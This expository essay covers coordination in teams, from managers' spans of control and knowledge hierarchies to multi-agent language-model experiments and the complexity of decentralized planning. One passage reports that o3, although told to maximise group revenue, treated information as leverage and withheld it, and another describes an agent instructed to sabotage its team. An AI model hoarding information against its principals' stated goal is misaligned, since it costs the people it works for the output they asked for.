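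A small calculation shows why spreading attention evenly can be wasteful. Suppose the ideal setting *x* for a task has mean 0 and variance 1, and its owner chooses *a*. Colleagues follow the task on a fraction *p* of days, when they match *a* exactly. On other days they assume 0. The owner cannot tell which days are which. If misfit has weight 4, the expected loss for a given *x* is

(*a* − *x*)² + 4(1 − *p*)*a*².

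The best choice is *a* = *x*/(1 + 4(1 − *p*)). If colleagues follow each of two tasks half the time, both owners move only a third of the way to their ideal settings, and the total loss averages 1.33. Concentrating attention on one task lowers the average total loss to 0.80. The owner of that task adapts fully and loses nothing, while the owner of the task that colleagues never follow moves a fifth of the way and bears the whole loss.

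Concentrating attention on one task works better than dividing it because the task's owner can respond more strongly when colleagues are watching, which in turn makes watching more useful. The owner becomes a leader in the sense that others adjust to that person's decisions, even though both tasks were equally important at the start. A team with enough attention to follow both tasks would not have to choose between them.

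### Spans in human organizations

Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006) found that chief executives' spans of control had widened in a sample of more than 300 large American firms. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven in the late 1990s, and firms removed levels between the chief executive and division heads.

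This rules out four subordinates as a fixed limit on a chief executive's attention, but it does not show how many a chief executive could handle if everyone shared the same goal. A manager's time also goes into checking work, settling disputes and rewarding effort. *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, by Halac and Prat, studies workers who value a manager's attention because it can bring them recognition. A manager of such workers may keep the group small partly to motivate them, even if one person could read the reports of a much larger group.

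Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, observe that economists have mostly studied motivation and coordination separately. A manager's span of seven subordinates reflects both. If subordinates who shared the manager's goals needed less checking, the manager could probably supervise more than seven, but there would still be a limit on how much the manager could read and decide. Reporting lines alone cannot show where that limit is.

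### Context windows as a limit on combining reports

Language models have a more definite limit, the context window, which is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the window holds *W* tokens and each report takes *m*, one agent can read at most *W*/*m* reports together. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, or fewer if it must also hold instructions and other material. More reports fit if they are shorter, but each then carries less information.

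Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out how this limit affects groups of agents. When all the agents report to one centre, the group stops benefiting from new members once the centre's window is full, whatever the budget. A tree of coordinators avoids this cap because each coordinator needs to read only the reports from the level directly below. Two levels with 100 reports per coordinator can cover 10,000 agents, but each level adds another chance to lose information.

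Their main results concern yes-or-no questions. Every agent gives an answer, and each coordinator passes on the majority view of the *b* answers it receives. An agent's edge is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so an agent that guesses has an edge of 0. Communication multiplies the edge by γ, which is 1 if coordinators always read messages correctly. The number ρ measures how strongly the agents' errors coincide. With probability ρ, all the answers reaching a coordinator are the same, and the vote adds nothing. Otherwise they are independent, and voting multiplies a small edge by a factor *g*, which depends on *b*. Each level therefore multiplies a small edge by

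α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)*g*).

If α is 1 or less, adding levels lowers the group's accuracy towards chance. If α is greater than 1, adding levels raises accuracy until it reaches a ceiling, which is below perfect accuracy whenever messages can be misread.

With five answers per coordinator, *g* is 1.875. Suppose a coordinator misreads one message in five, so that γ is 0.6. If errors are independent, α is 1.125, and a tree of agents that are each right 52.5% of the time becomes more accurate as levels are added, approaching about 85%. If ρ is 0.5, α falls to 0.86, and the final answer becomes little better than a coin toss. α drops below 1, and added levels start to reduce accuracy, when ρ exceeds about 0.24.

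A tree that improves accuracy may still be a poor use of the budget, since one agent could use the same budget to think longer. Suppose a single agent's edge grows in proportion to its budget raised to the power β. Liu and colleagues define *s* = log α / log *b*, which measures how quickly the tree's edge grows with the number of agents before it approaches the ceiling. In that range, the tree can outperform the single agent only if *s* exceeds β and the budget is large enough. In the example with independent errors, *s* is only about 0.07. It cannot exceed 0.5 when agents send yes-or-no answers and coordinators take majority votes.

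Liu and colleagues also prove that, without a limit on context, a centre that reads every agent's message and uses the information as well as possible does at least as well as a hierarchy. A hierarchy is therefore useful only when some constraint, such as the context window, prevents the centre from reading all the messages or making the best use of them.

These thresholds depend on the strong assumptions that coordinators count answers without weighing the reasons behind them and that one number describes how errors coincide at every level. Liu and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations that made the same assumptions and did not run language models. The cap of *W*/*m* is more secure because it follows from the size of the window. A larger window raises the cap, but a model that can fit 100 reports into its window may still fail to use them all well.

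### Ten agents against twenty

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups of language model agents. The ten agents in each group ran the same model and had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. They began with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what, messages were free and unlimited, and agents kept a copy of any piece they sent. A scripted policy completed about 204 tasks over 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task.

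When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents, they reported steep drops in what they call pipeline efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these two figures measure different things. The first is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they held the necessary pieces. The second is total output divided by 400, roughly the most tasks that 20 agents could complete. For a fair comparison, the first two columns of figures below divide output by 200 tasks for ten agents and 400 for 20. The other two columns compare output with the scripted policy's in tests with ten agents.

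| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents | 10 agents, requests automated | 10 agents, replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 73.2% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 50.9% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 51.4% | 46.8% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 20.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 30.3% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 27.1% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
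| o3 | 17.2% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Six of the eight models did worse in the larger group. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had drops large enough that the 95% confidence intervals for the two group sizes do not overlap. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to collapse, but its results varied widely from run to run.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the decline to overload, saying that each agent in a larger group faces a more complex planning problem and has more possible actions to consider. Messages per completed task rose from 3.1 to 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 3.5 to 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, which fits this explanation. They also rose for the scripted policy, from 7.7 to 11.5, so at least some of the increase came from the larger group and not from the models' mistakes.

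The share of requests that agents answered fell by 15% for every model. It fell by the same amount for the scripted policy, which never refuses a request, so the drop cannot be evidence that agents became less willing to help.

The tests with ten agents separate the two explanations better. In the first, the system sent all the requests automatically, so an agent mainly had to supply what others had asked for. In the second, the system supplied all the replies, so an agent only had to ask for pieces and submit its tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached only 15.2% of the scripted policy's output in the first test but 94.9% in the second. Its private reasoning often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, and a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output. Telling o3 to pursue the group's goal had not been enough to make it do that, and much of its lost output therefore resembles the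 effect of incentive conflict.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. They supplied information readily and lost more output when they had to do the asking and submitting. These two models also had the clearest declines at 20 agents, so overload is the likelier explanation for them. But Yadav and colleagues did not repeat the automated tests with 20 agents, so their results do not rule out a drop in willingness to help.

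## Sending problems to those who can solve them

A group can save its experts' time by having other members handle the common problems and pass on only the ones they cannot solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, credit the economist Luis Garicano with the standard model of this arrangement, the knowledge hierarchy, which he published in 2000. The model leaves out conflicts of interest, so all the costs it describes remain even when everyone shares the same goals.

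### How many workers one expert can serve

Each worker meets one problem per period and either solves it or asks an expert. Each question takes up a fraction *h* of the expert's period, whether or not the expert can answer it, because the expert has to hear the problem to find out. This is the helping cost. If workers leave a share *u* of their problems unsolved, *n* workers send *nu* questions, which take *hnu* of the expert's time. The expert is fully occupied when *hnu* = 1, so the span is

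*n* = 1/(*hu*).

With *h* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.2, one expert serves 50 workers. If *u* doubles to 0.4, the same expert serves only 25.

Suppose the expert can solve every problem. If all 51 people work alone, the workers solve 40 problems per period and the expert solves one. If the expert answers questions instead, the group solves 50. This is a gain of nine, because the expert gives up one problem and helps solve ten that the workers could not solve alone. An expert who could answer only half the questions would still spend the whole period on them, and the gain would fall to 4.1.

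Adding another layer can save the time of the scarcest experts. A thousand workers send 200 questions per period, which keep 20 experts busy. If those experts can answer 90% of the questions, they pass the other 20 to two people at the top. Experts at both layers then spend time on the hardest problems, but the group needs only two people who can solve them.

Knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so an expert can serve more of them. The most knowledgeable experts should therefore serve the most knowledgeable workers, and in Ide and Talamàs's version of the model, competing firms match them this way. Ide and Talamàs also prove that this arrangement maximises total output. People who all wanted only to maximise output could do no better, and each question would still take just as long to answer. The proof assumes that everyone can see how much everyone else knows.

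### Training workers or answering their questions

A group can reduce the number of questions experts receive by teaching its workers more. Suppose a period of expert time costs 1 and each question takes *h* periods of it. If a type of problem comes up with probability *f*, leaving it to the expert costs *hf* per worker. Learning and remembering how to solve it costs each worker *c* per period, so it is worth learning when *f* is greater than *c*/*h*. This ignores the cost of training the experts, which is spread over many workers. Workers should therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass on the rare ones.

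The table applies this rule to four types of problem, which come up with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.08.

| Case | Helping cost *h* | Learning cost *c* | Types workers learn | Share passed on | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.20 | 50 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Cheaper learning | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.08 | 125 |

When learning gets easier, workers decide more for themselves and each expert has a wider span. Easier communication makes workers rely more on experts, because asking is now easier than learning. If the workers' training stayed the same, halving the helping cost would double the span from 50 to 100. In the example, though, the group does better by training workers less, and their extra questions reduce the span to 40.

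### Evidence from firms

In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested these predictions on firms in the United States and seven European countries. They treated planning software for plant managers and computer-aided design and manufacturing for production workers as technologies that make information easier to obtain. Both were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Data networks, which make communication cheaper, were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers. To check that firms' own choices of technology were not producing the pattern, Bloom and colleagues also used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation, and their findings held.

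The opposite effects on autonomy are good evidence for the model, because a general tendency for modern firms to trust their staff more would not produce them. They don't rule out motives altogether, since a head office that distrusts its managers might use a data network to check up on a plant more easily.

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) studied what happens to existing workers when a French manufacturing firm adds a layer. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, they used occupations to divide each firm's employees into layers. They found that firms that expanded substantially added layers and paid lower average wages in every layer they already had, while firms that expanded only a little, without reorganizing, paid higher average wages in every layer. The model can explain the lower wages. Once there is someone new above them to take the difficult problems, people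 in the existing layers need to know less, so the firm can hire less knowledgeable people. However, wages measure knowledge only indirectly, since they also depend on bargaining and on who is willing to work for a growing firm.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on American lawyers' earnings and the organization of their work to estimate that hierarchical production raises the legal industry's output by at least 30%. They obtained this figure by fitting a knowledge-hierarchy model to the data, so it is only as reliable as the model. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, who both helped develop the theory, reviewed the research in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (2015). They called the empirical literature "nascent" but judged that it had so far supported the theory.

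### When nobody knows whom to ask

In a knowledge hierarchy, a worker with an unsolved problem always knows to send it one layer up, where people know more. This rule fails when problems differ in kind. A hospital pharmacist and a radiologist, for example, each know things the other doesn't, and neither is above the other. The worker then has to find the right specialist, which is a small-scale version of Wentworth's matching problem.

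Suppose one of 20 specialists can solve a problem, but nobody knows which. A worker who asks them in random order will ask 10.5 on average, including the one who has the answer. If each question takes 0.1 of a specialist's period, solving the problem uses 1.05 periods of specialist time instead of 0.1. With *k* questions per problem, the number of workers each specialist can support is 1/(*huk*). In the earlier example, the number falls from 50 to fewer than five. Sending the problem to all 20 specialists at once would be quicker, but it would use two periods of their time.

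An accurate directory cuts the search to one question. If an entry is wrong, the worker wastes that question and then has to search the other 19 specialists, which takes ten more questions on average. If a share *e* of the entries are wrong, each problem therefore takes an average of 1 + 10*e* questions. With a fifth of the entries wrong, the average is three questions, so the specialists spend two-thirds of their helping time on search.

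Directory entries go out of date as people learn, forget, move and leave, so someone has to spend time correcting them. This is worth more time when people use the directory often, because an error in a popular entry misdirects more questions. The language model agents that Yadav and colleagues tested had an accurate public directory that took no effort to use or maintain, so their results do not include the time needed for corrections.

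A human dispatcher can do the same job as a directory and also interpret a badly described problem. But the dispatcher has to read every problem, so the group again depends on one person's limited attention.

### Vocabularies that suit one unit

Finding the right person may not help if the two people use words differently. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, study which technical vocabulary a group should use when its members can learn only a limited number of words. In their model, a salesperson hears a client's problem and describes it to an engineer in one word. The engineer then has to work out which of the problems covered by that word the client has. If word *k* covers *nₖ* problems and comes up with probability *pₖ*, the expected cost of diagnosis is

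Σₖ *pₖ* · *d*(*nₖ*),

where *d* rises with the number of problems. The best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

In a simple example, a business has two units, each client has one of three problems, and there are only two words to describe them. In unit A, 80% of clients have problem 3, and 10% have each of the others. If unit A uses one word for problem 3 and another for problems 1 and 2, its engineer considers an average of 1.2 possibilities per client. In unit B, 80% of clients have problem 1, and 10% have each of the others, so the best vocabulary gives problem 1 its own word, and the average is again 1.2. If unit B used unit A's vocabulary, its engineer would consider an average of 1.9. A shared vocabulary therefore raises the average across the two units from 1.2 to 1.55.

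The units might still want to share a vocabulary so that they can serve each other's clients. Suppose each unit receives either no clients or two in each period, with equal probability, and its one engineer can serve only one. Working separately, the two units serve an average of one client per period between them. If an idle engineer can take the other unit's second client, the average rises to 1.5.

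The units could also keep their own vocabularies and hire a translator who knows both. Each engineer would then hear every problem in the vocabulary best suited to the mix of clients that engineer serves. A third of those clients come from the other unit, so the engineer considers 1.43 possibilities on average. The table shows each arrangement's value per period if a client is worth 1 and the translator costs 0.065.

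| Cost of considering one possibility | Separate units | Shared vocabulary | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.580 | 0.686 | 0.683 |
| 0.45 | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.468 |
| 0.55 | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

Crémer and colleagues prove that in their model, if a translator is cheap enough, the shared vocabulary is best when vague descriptions do little harm and separate units are best when such descriptions do a lot. In between, hiring the translator is best. In their account, a manager is partly a translator between units, and so is useful even when no one needs supervision. A common vocabulary lets a firm operate with fewer managers.

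An accident in 1994 illustrates the danger of mismatched vocabularies. Two American Air Force fighters shot down two American Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board, and investigators found no individual guilty. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots took the word to exclude them. The Army pilots therefore did not think the rules for the no-fly zone applied to their flight, and the fighter pilots did not expect to meet American helicopters there. The two services also used the same abbreviation for opposite areas and interpreted the rules for electronic identification differently.

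The Broad Institute, a genomics centre, had a milder version of the problem. Its biologists and engineers talked easily within their own groups, but the two groups did not understand each other. In 2002 and 2003, the institute introduced a common vocabulary based on statistical process control. Citing an interview with the director of sequencing operations, Crémer and colleagues report that coordination between the groups improved and that managers spent less time on it.

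### One AI model in the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the knowledge hierarchy. Firms rent computing power and turn it into AI agents, which all have the same knowledge because they run the same model. An autonomous agent can work on problems itself or answer other people's questions. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

In this model, AI agents in a firm never ask each other for help, because an AI expert could solve only the problems that an AI worker had already solved. The agents can ask people for help, answer people's questions or work alone. The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows.

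Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it knows about as much as the people who were workers before it arrived. When a basic AI arrives, the most knowledgeable human experts switch to helping AI agents, so less knowledgeable experts help the remaining human workers. Some former workers become experts. An "advanced" AI knows about as much as the experts did before it arrived. It answers questions from the least knowledgeable people, and some human experts return to routine work.

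In their numerical examples, Ide and Talamàs assume that people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that answering a question takes an expert half a period. Solving their model with these values and a solved problem worth 1 gives the following wages.

| Person | Without AI | AI that solves 42.5% of problems | AI that solves 85% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
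| Can solve everything alone | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The person who can solve every problem gains whether AI is basic or advanced, because AI supplies a better or cheaper team of workers. The person who can solve none loses when AI is basic and gains when it is advanced enough to give good answers.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise people and cannot take on problems itself. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, since it doesn't compete with them for routine work, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

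These results depend most on the assumption that all AI agents have the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs defend it by arguing that users move to the best available model. In an extension, weaker models remain in use alongside better ones only if they need much less computing power. A group could then form a hierarchy in which weaker models pass hard problems to a stronger one, but its members would no longer share the same training.

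### What copies still have to ask one another

The same reasoning applies to a group of copies of one model. Suppose each of a thousand copies can solve 85% of its problems. Each period, 150 problems remain unsolved because they require knowledge that none of the copies has. If a question takes 0.1 of a period, asking another copy about each of these problems would use 15 periods of work and solve none. The copies would therefore have no reason to ask one another about what they learned in training, which would save the time spent on helping but leave the problems unsolved.

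A second copy may still solve a problem that the first one failed to solve, because models often give different answers on different attempts. But the second copy has the same knowledge as the first, which could have tried again itself. A copy with more time or better tools can also act as an expert for the others, which makes the group a hierarchy again.

Copies do have to ask each other about what they have seen or done since training. For example, one copy may have heard from a customer that a deadline has moved, and another may have found that a database loses long records. The span formula still applies if *u* is the share of tasks for which a copy needs something another copy has learned on the job.

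It may also be harder to tell which copy knows what. People can often guess what a colleague knows from their job title, reputation or office, but a hundred copies have none of these unless someone assigns them. If one copy needed to find the copy that ran a particular test and asked the others at random, it would have to question 50 of the other 99 on average. A searchable log of everyone's work would make the search much quicker, if the copies record their findings in enough detail and correct the log when conditions change.

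Differences in vocabulary should be less of a problem for copies, because they learned the same technical language in training. Their vocabularies could still diverge if groups working on different tasks invented their own labels and abbreviations.

### Following the best-informed member

If a group finds the member who knows most, the others still have to use what that member tells them. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four language model agents. The agents discussed each task for four rounds, then answered separately, and the majority answer became the team's answer.

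In two of the tasks, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. Pappu and colleagues measured how far the team's ranking was from one by specialists. In a third task, the team ranked four candidates in a student election. In one version of each task, a single agent received all the useful information. Some teams were four copies of one model, so they directly test what copies do when one knows something the others don't.

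When Pappu and colleagues didn't tell the teams which agent was the expert, the teams' errors exceeded the expert's by 79% in the moon task, 56% in the yacht task and 99% in the election task. When they named the expert, the excess was 82%, 59% and 74%. None of these changes was large compared with the variation between runs. For the yacht task, they report the same pattern in each type of team, including the teams of four copies. The teams could have eliminated the excess error by submitting the named expert's ranking unchanged.

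Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that human teams usually match their best member on such tasks once they know who it is. The agents tended to compromise instead. In one moon task, the named expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse in the moon and election tasks, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. These correlations do not prove that compromising caused the errors. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert in all three tasks.

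These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two inexpensive models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues then tested teams of different models, some of which included the much stronger GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows what a team would score if it always followed the member best placed to answer the question.

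| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | Best member on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

In Pappu and colleagues' study, teams that were told who their experts were fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of them. The paper concludes that the shortfall is 6.3% to 41.1% even when teams know who the experts are, but those figures come from teams that had not been told. The teams that had been told beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, although some of these leads are too small to mean much with 100 questions. Naming the expert closed 41% to 80% of the gap on those four. Much of the loss on these questions therefore came from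 not knowing whom to follow, whereas knowing made almost no difference in the moon and yacht tasks.

The benchmark teams also received more accurate labels for the expert than a working group could expect. Pappu and colleagues chose the expert for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly. A real team would have to judge expertise from past performance or the quality of an argument, and would sometimes follow the wrong member.

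Compromise has some value when a team may have misidentified its expert. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results got only slightly worse, which the researchers suggest is because averaging diluted the saboteur's advice as it had the experts'. A team that always followed its named expert would lose this protection whenever the wrong agent was named.

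## The difficulty of computing a joint plan

A team can agree on its goal, know every relevant probability and still be unable to work out what each member should do. Computer scientists have studied how much computation it takes to find the best decision rules, especially in tasks where members act repeatedly and each action can change what they observe next.

### Counting the plans

The standard model of such tasks is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the environment is in some state and each agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine the agents' shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. It doesn't see what the others observe, so it has to choose its actions using only its own history. The task is to find a plan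 for each agent so that together the plans maximize the expected total reward over *T* steps.

Suppose two robots are searching a damaged building. At each step, a robot can advance or wait, and its sensor then reads "clear" or "blocked". A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of readings. It needs one action before the first reading, two for the possible first readings, four for the possible pairs of readings, and so on. Over *T* steps that makes 2*ᵀ* − 1 choices between two actions, so each robot has 2^(2*ᵀ* − 1) possible plans.

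| Steps | Choices in one plan | Plans per robot | Joint plans for two robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that checked a billion joint plans per second would need 146 years for the five-step task. The table leaves out plans that choose actions at random, which a team never needs if it can give each member its own plan. With *a* actions, *o* observations and *T* steps, each agent has *a*^((*oᵀ* − 1)/(*o* − 1)) plans, and the number of joint plans for *N* agents is that number raised to the power *N*.

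A large number of plans doesn't prove that the best one is hard to find. A route planner finds the shortest route between two cities without listing every possible route. A single robot would also have 2.1 billion plans for five steps, but there are much better ways to plan for it than trying them all.

### Why two agents are harder than one

An agent that always sees the current state can ignore its history. It can find the best action for every state at the last step, then work back to the first step, using the results from each step to find the best actions at the one before. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), this planning takes on the order of *K*⁴ operations if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most *K*. The problem is therefore in the class P, the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a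 fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

A single agent that sees the state imperfectly can replace its history with a list of each state's probability and plan from that list. There may be a huge number of such lists, and the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though doing so may take a very long time.

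With two agents, these shortcuts fail. The best action for one depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on what the other has seen and how it plans to respond. Knowing the probability of each state is therefore not enough, and a planner cannot choose even the last step of one agent's plan without knowing the other's.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for even two agents is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no method can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. They have no such proof for P and PSPACE, so a fast method for a single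 agent with imperfect observations could still exist, though few expect one. Most specialists also believe that NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If they are right, some Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve.

The problem is still NEXP-complete when the two agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state. If the agents could pool their observations, the problem would be in P.

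The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles, where only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other. A short description can specify an enormous board, since 20 binary digits for each coordinate are enough for about a trillion squares. Bernstein and colleagues turned this puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent receives the address of one randomly chosen square, one digit at a time, and must name a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The agents then repeat their addresses, and a hidden check on one digit of each address makes lying risky. They lose points if they named different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares.

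The method resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. The agents can be certain of losing no points only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board, so finding out whether a perfect plan exists means solving the puzzle. A single agent that saw both addresses would only have to choose two tiles that fit together. For the board with a trillion squares, the task lasts only 84 steps. The agents can talk for as long as they like before the task starts, but talking doesn't help if neither can find a tiling.

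Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that the hardness result extends to approximate solutions, so settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't avoid the problem in general.

### Hard problems with a single decision

Planning can be hard even if each member acts only once. Suppose two members each make an observation and choose an action without communicating, and a table lists the acceptable pairs of actions for each pair of observations. The planner only has to find out whether each member can be given a rule for choosing an action from their own observation so that the resulting pair is always acceptable.

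*On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) showed that finding an acceptable joint plan is easy for two members with two possible actions each. Fixing one member's action for one observation may force the other member's action for another, and the planner can follow these forced choices until they end or lead to a contradiction. If one member has a third action, ruling out one action can still leave two, so the next choice may not be forced. The problem is then NP-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) proved that the problem is also NP-complete for three members with two actions each. A single person who saw all the observations could look up an acceptable combination in the table.

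Tsitsiklis and Athans also studied two sensors that each send a one-bit message to a centre, which has to decide between two hypotheses. If the sensors' readings are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor needs only a threshold for how strongly a reading favours one hypothesis. With 20 possible readings per sensor, the planner has to compare only 441 pairs of rules. If the readings are not independent in this way, the best rules may not use thresholds, and there are about 1.1 trillion pairs to consider. The general problem is NP-complete even when the two readings together always reveal the true hypothesis.

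The general team problem therefore remains NP-hard even for two members with two actions each. The two engineers avoided this difficulty because they could change widths by small amounts and their loss has a single lowest point. When the choices are separate options, a team may have many person-by-person optimal sets of rules. Tsitsiklis and Athans argue that finding one of these sets is relatively easy, but there is no simple way to tell whether it is the best.

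### Actions that carry signals

Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that planning can be hard even when every cost is quadratic and every random quantity is normally distributed. His example has two controllers who want to bring an object to position 0. The first sees its starting position *x* exactly but pays for moving it. The second can move it for free but sees its new position with a random error. If the first controller moves it by *u*, and the second then moves it back by *v*, the cost is

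*k*²*u*² + (*x* + *u* − *v*)².

Suppose *x* has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the second controller's reading has an error with standard deviation 1, and *k* is 0.2. If the first controller does nothing, the second can estimate the position fairly well, and the expected cost is 0.962. If the first controller makes the whole correction, the cost is 1. The best linear rules, which move the object by fixed proportions of what each controller sees, reduce the expected cost only to 0.960.

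A simple nonlinear rule does much better, with an expected cost of 0.40. The first controller moves the object to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer. These positions are so far apart that the second controller can almost always tell from a noisy reading which one the object is at, and can then return it almost exactly to 0. The first controller's move changes the object's position and makes that position easier for the second controller to identify. Radner's theorem on team-optimal rules doesn't apply, because one member's action affects what the other observes.

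More elaborate versions of this rule use a row of target positions. Mitter and Sahai showed that, for some values of *k* and the standard deviation, such rules outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Researchers have not found the optimal rules. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) could start only from person-by-person optimal rules.

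If the first controller could report *x* exactly, the second would cancel it and the cost would be 0. A noisy channel, however, isn't enough to make the problem easy. According to *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the channel has any fixed quality, however good. Grover and Sahai (2010) report in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the problem can be solved approximately, using rules based on a row of target positions that stay within a constant factor of the best possible cost.

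### What makes planning easier

Free and instant communication turns a Dec-POMDP into a problem for a single planner that receives every observation and chooses every action. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if the pooled observations don't fully reveal the state. The planner also has to consider every combination of actions, and 20 agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 combinations per step.

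Delays quickly reduce this advantage. Bernstein and colleagues cite a tractable method for agents that share what they know at every step, even if the information arrives one step late. For agents that share only every *K* steps, they cite a method in which the number of states grows doubly exponentially with *K*.

Sending members more information than they need can also be worthwhile. Finding the smallest sufficient set of messages is itself intractable, so Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest that redundant messages may save a great deal of planning. This is a good trade when sending messages takes few resources, though real links do use some.

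Tasks that hardly affect one another are easier to plan. If they don't affect one another at all, each agent can plan alone. Suppose instead that each robot sees its own situation perfectly and that neither robot's actions affect the other's situation, but the reward depends on what both do. A robot's earlier history then gives it no useful information about the other robot, so each plan needs only one action per situation at each step. With two possible situations, two actions and a known starting point, each robot has 512 plans for five steps. The pair has 262,144 joint plans, compared with 4.6 × 10¹⁸ if each robot's actions could depend on its full history.

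A joint plan is also easier to compute when each member can guess roughly what the others have seen. Tsitsiklis and Athans give a fast method for two members who measure the same quantity with errors of limited size and must choose compatible actions.

Another easy case is a large team of interchangeable members. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider teams in which it matters how many members do each thing, but not which ones. A planner can then decide how many members should follow each individual plan. With two actions, two observations and two steps, each member has eight possible plans. A team of twelve therefore has 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint plans, but there are only 50,388 ways to choose how many members follow each plan. If the number of steps and the number of types of member stay fixed, planning time grows only polynomially with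 team size.

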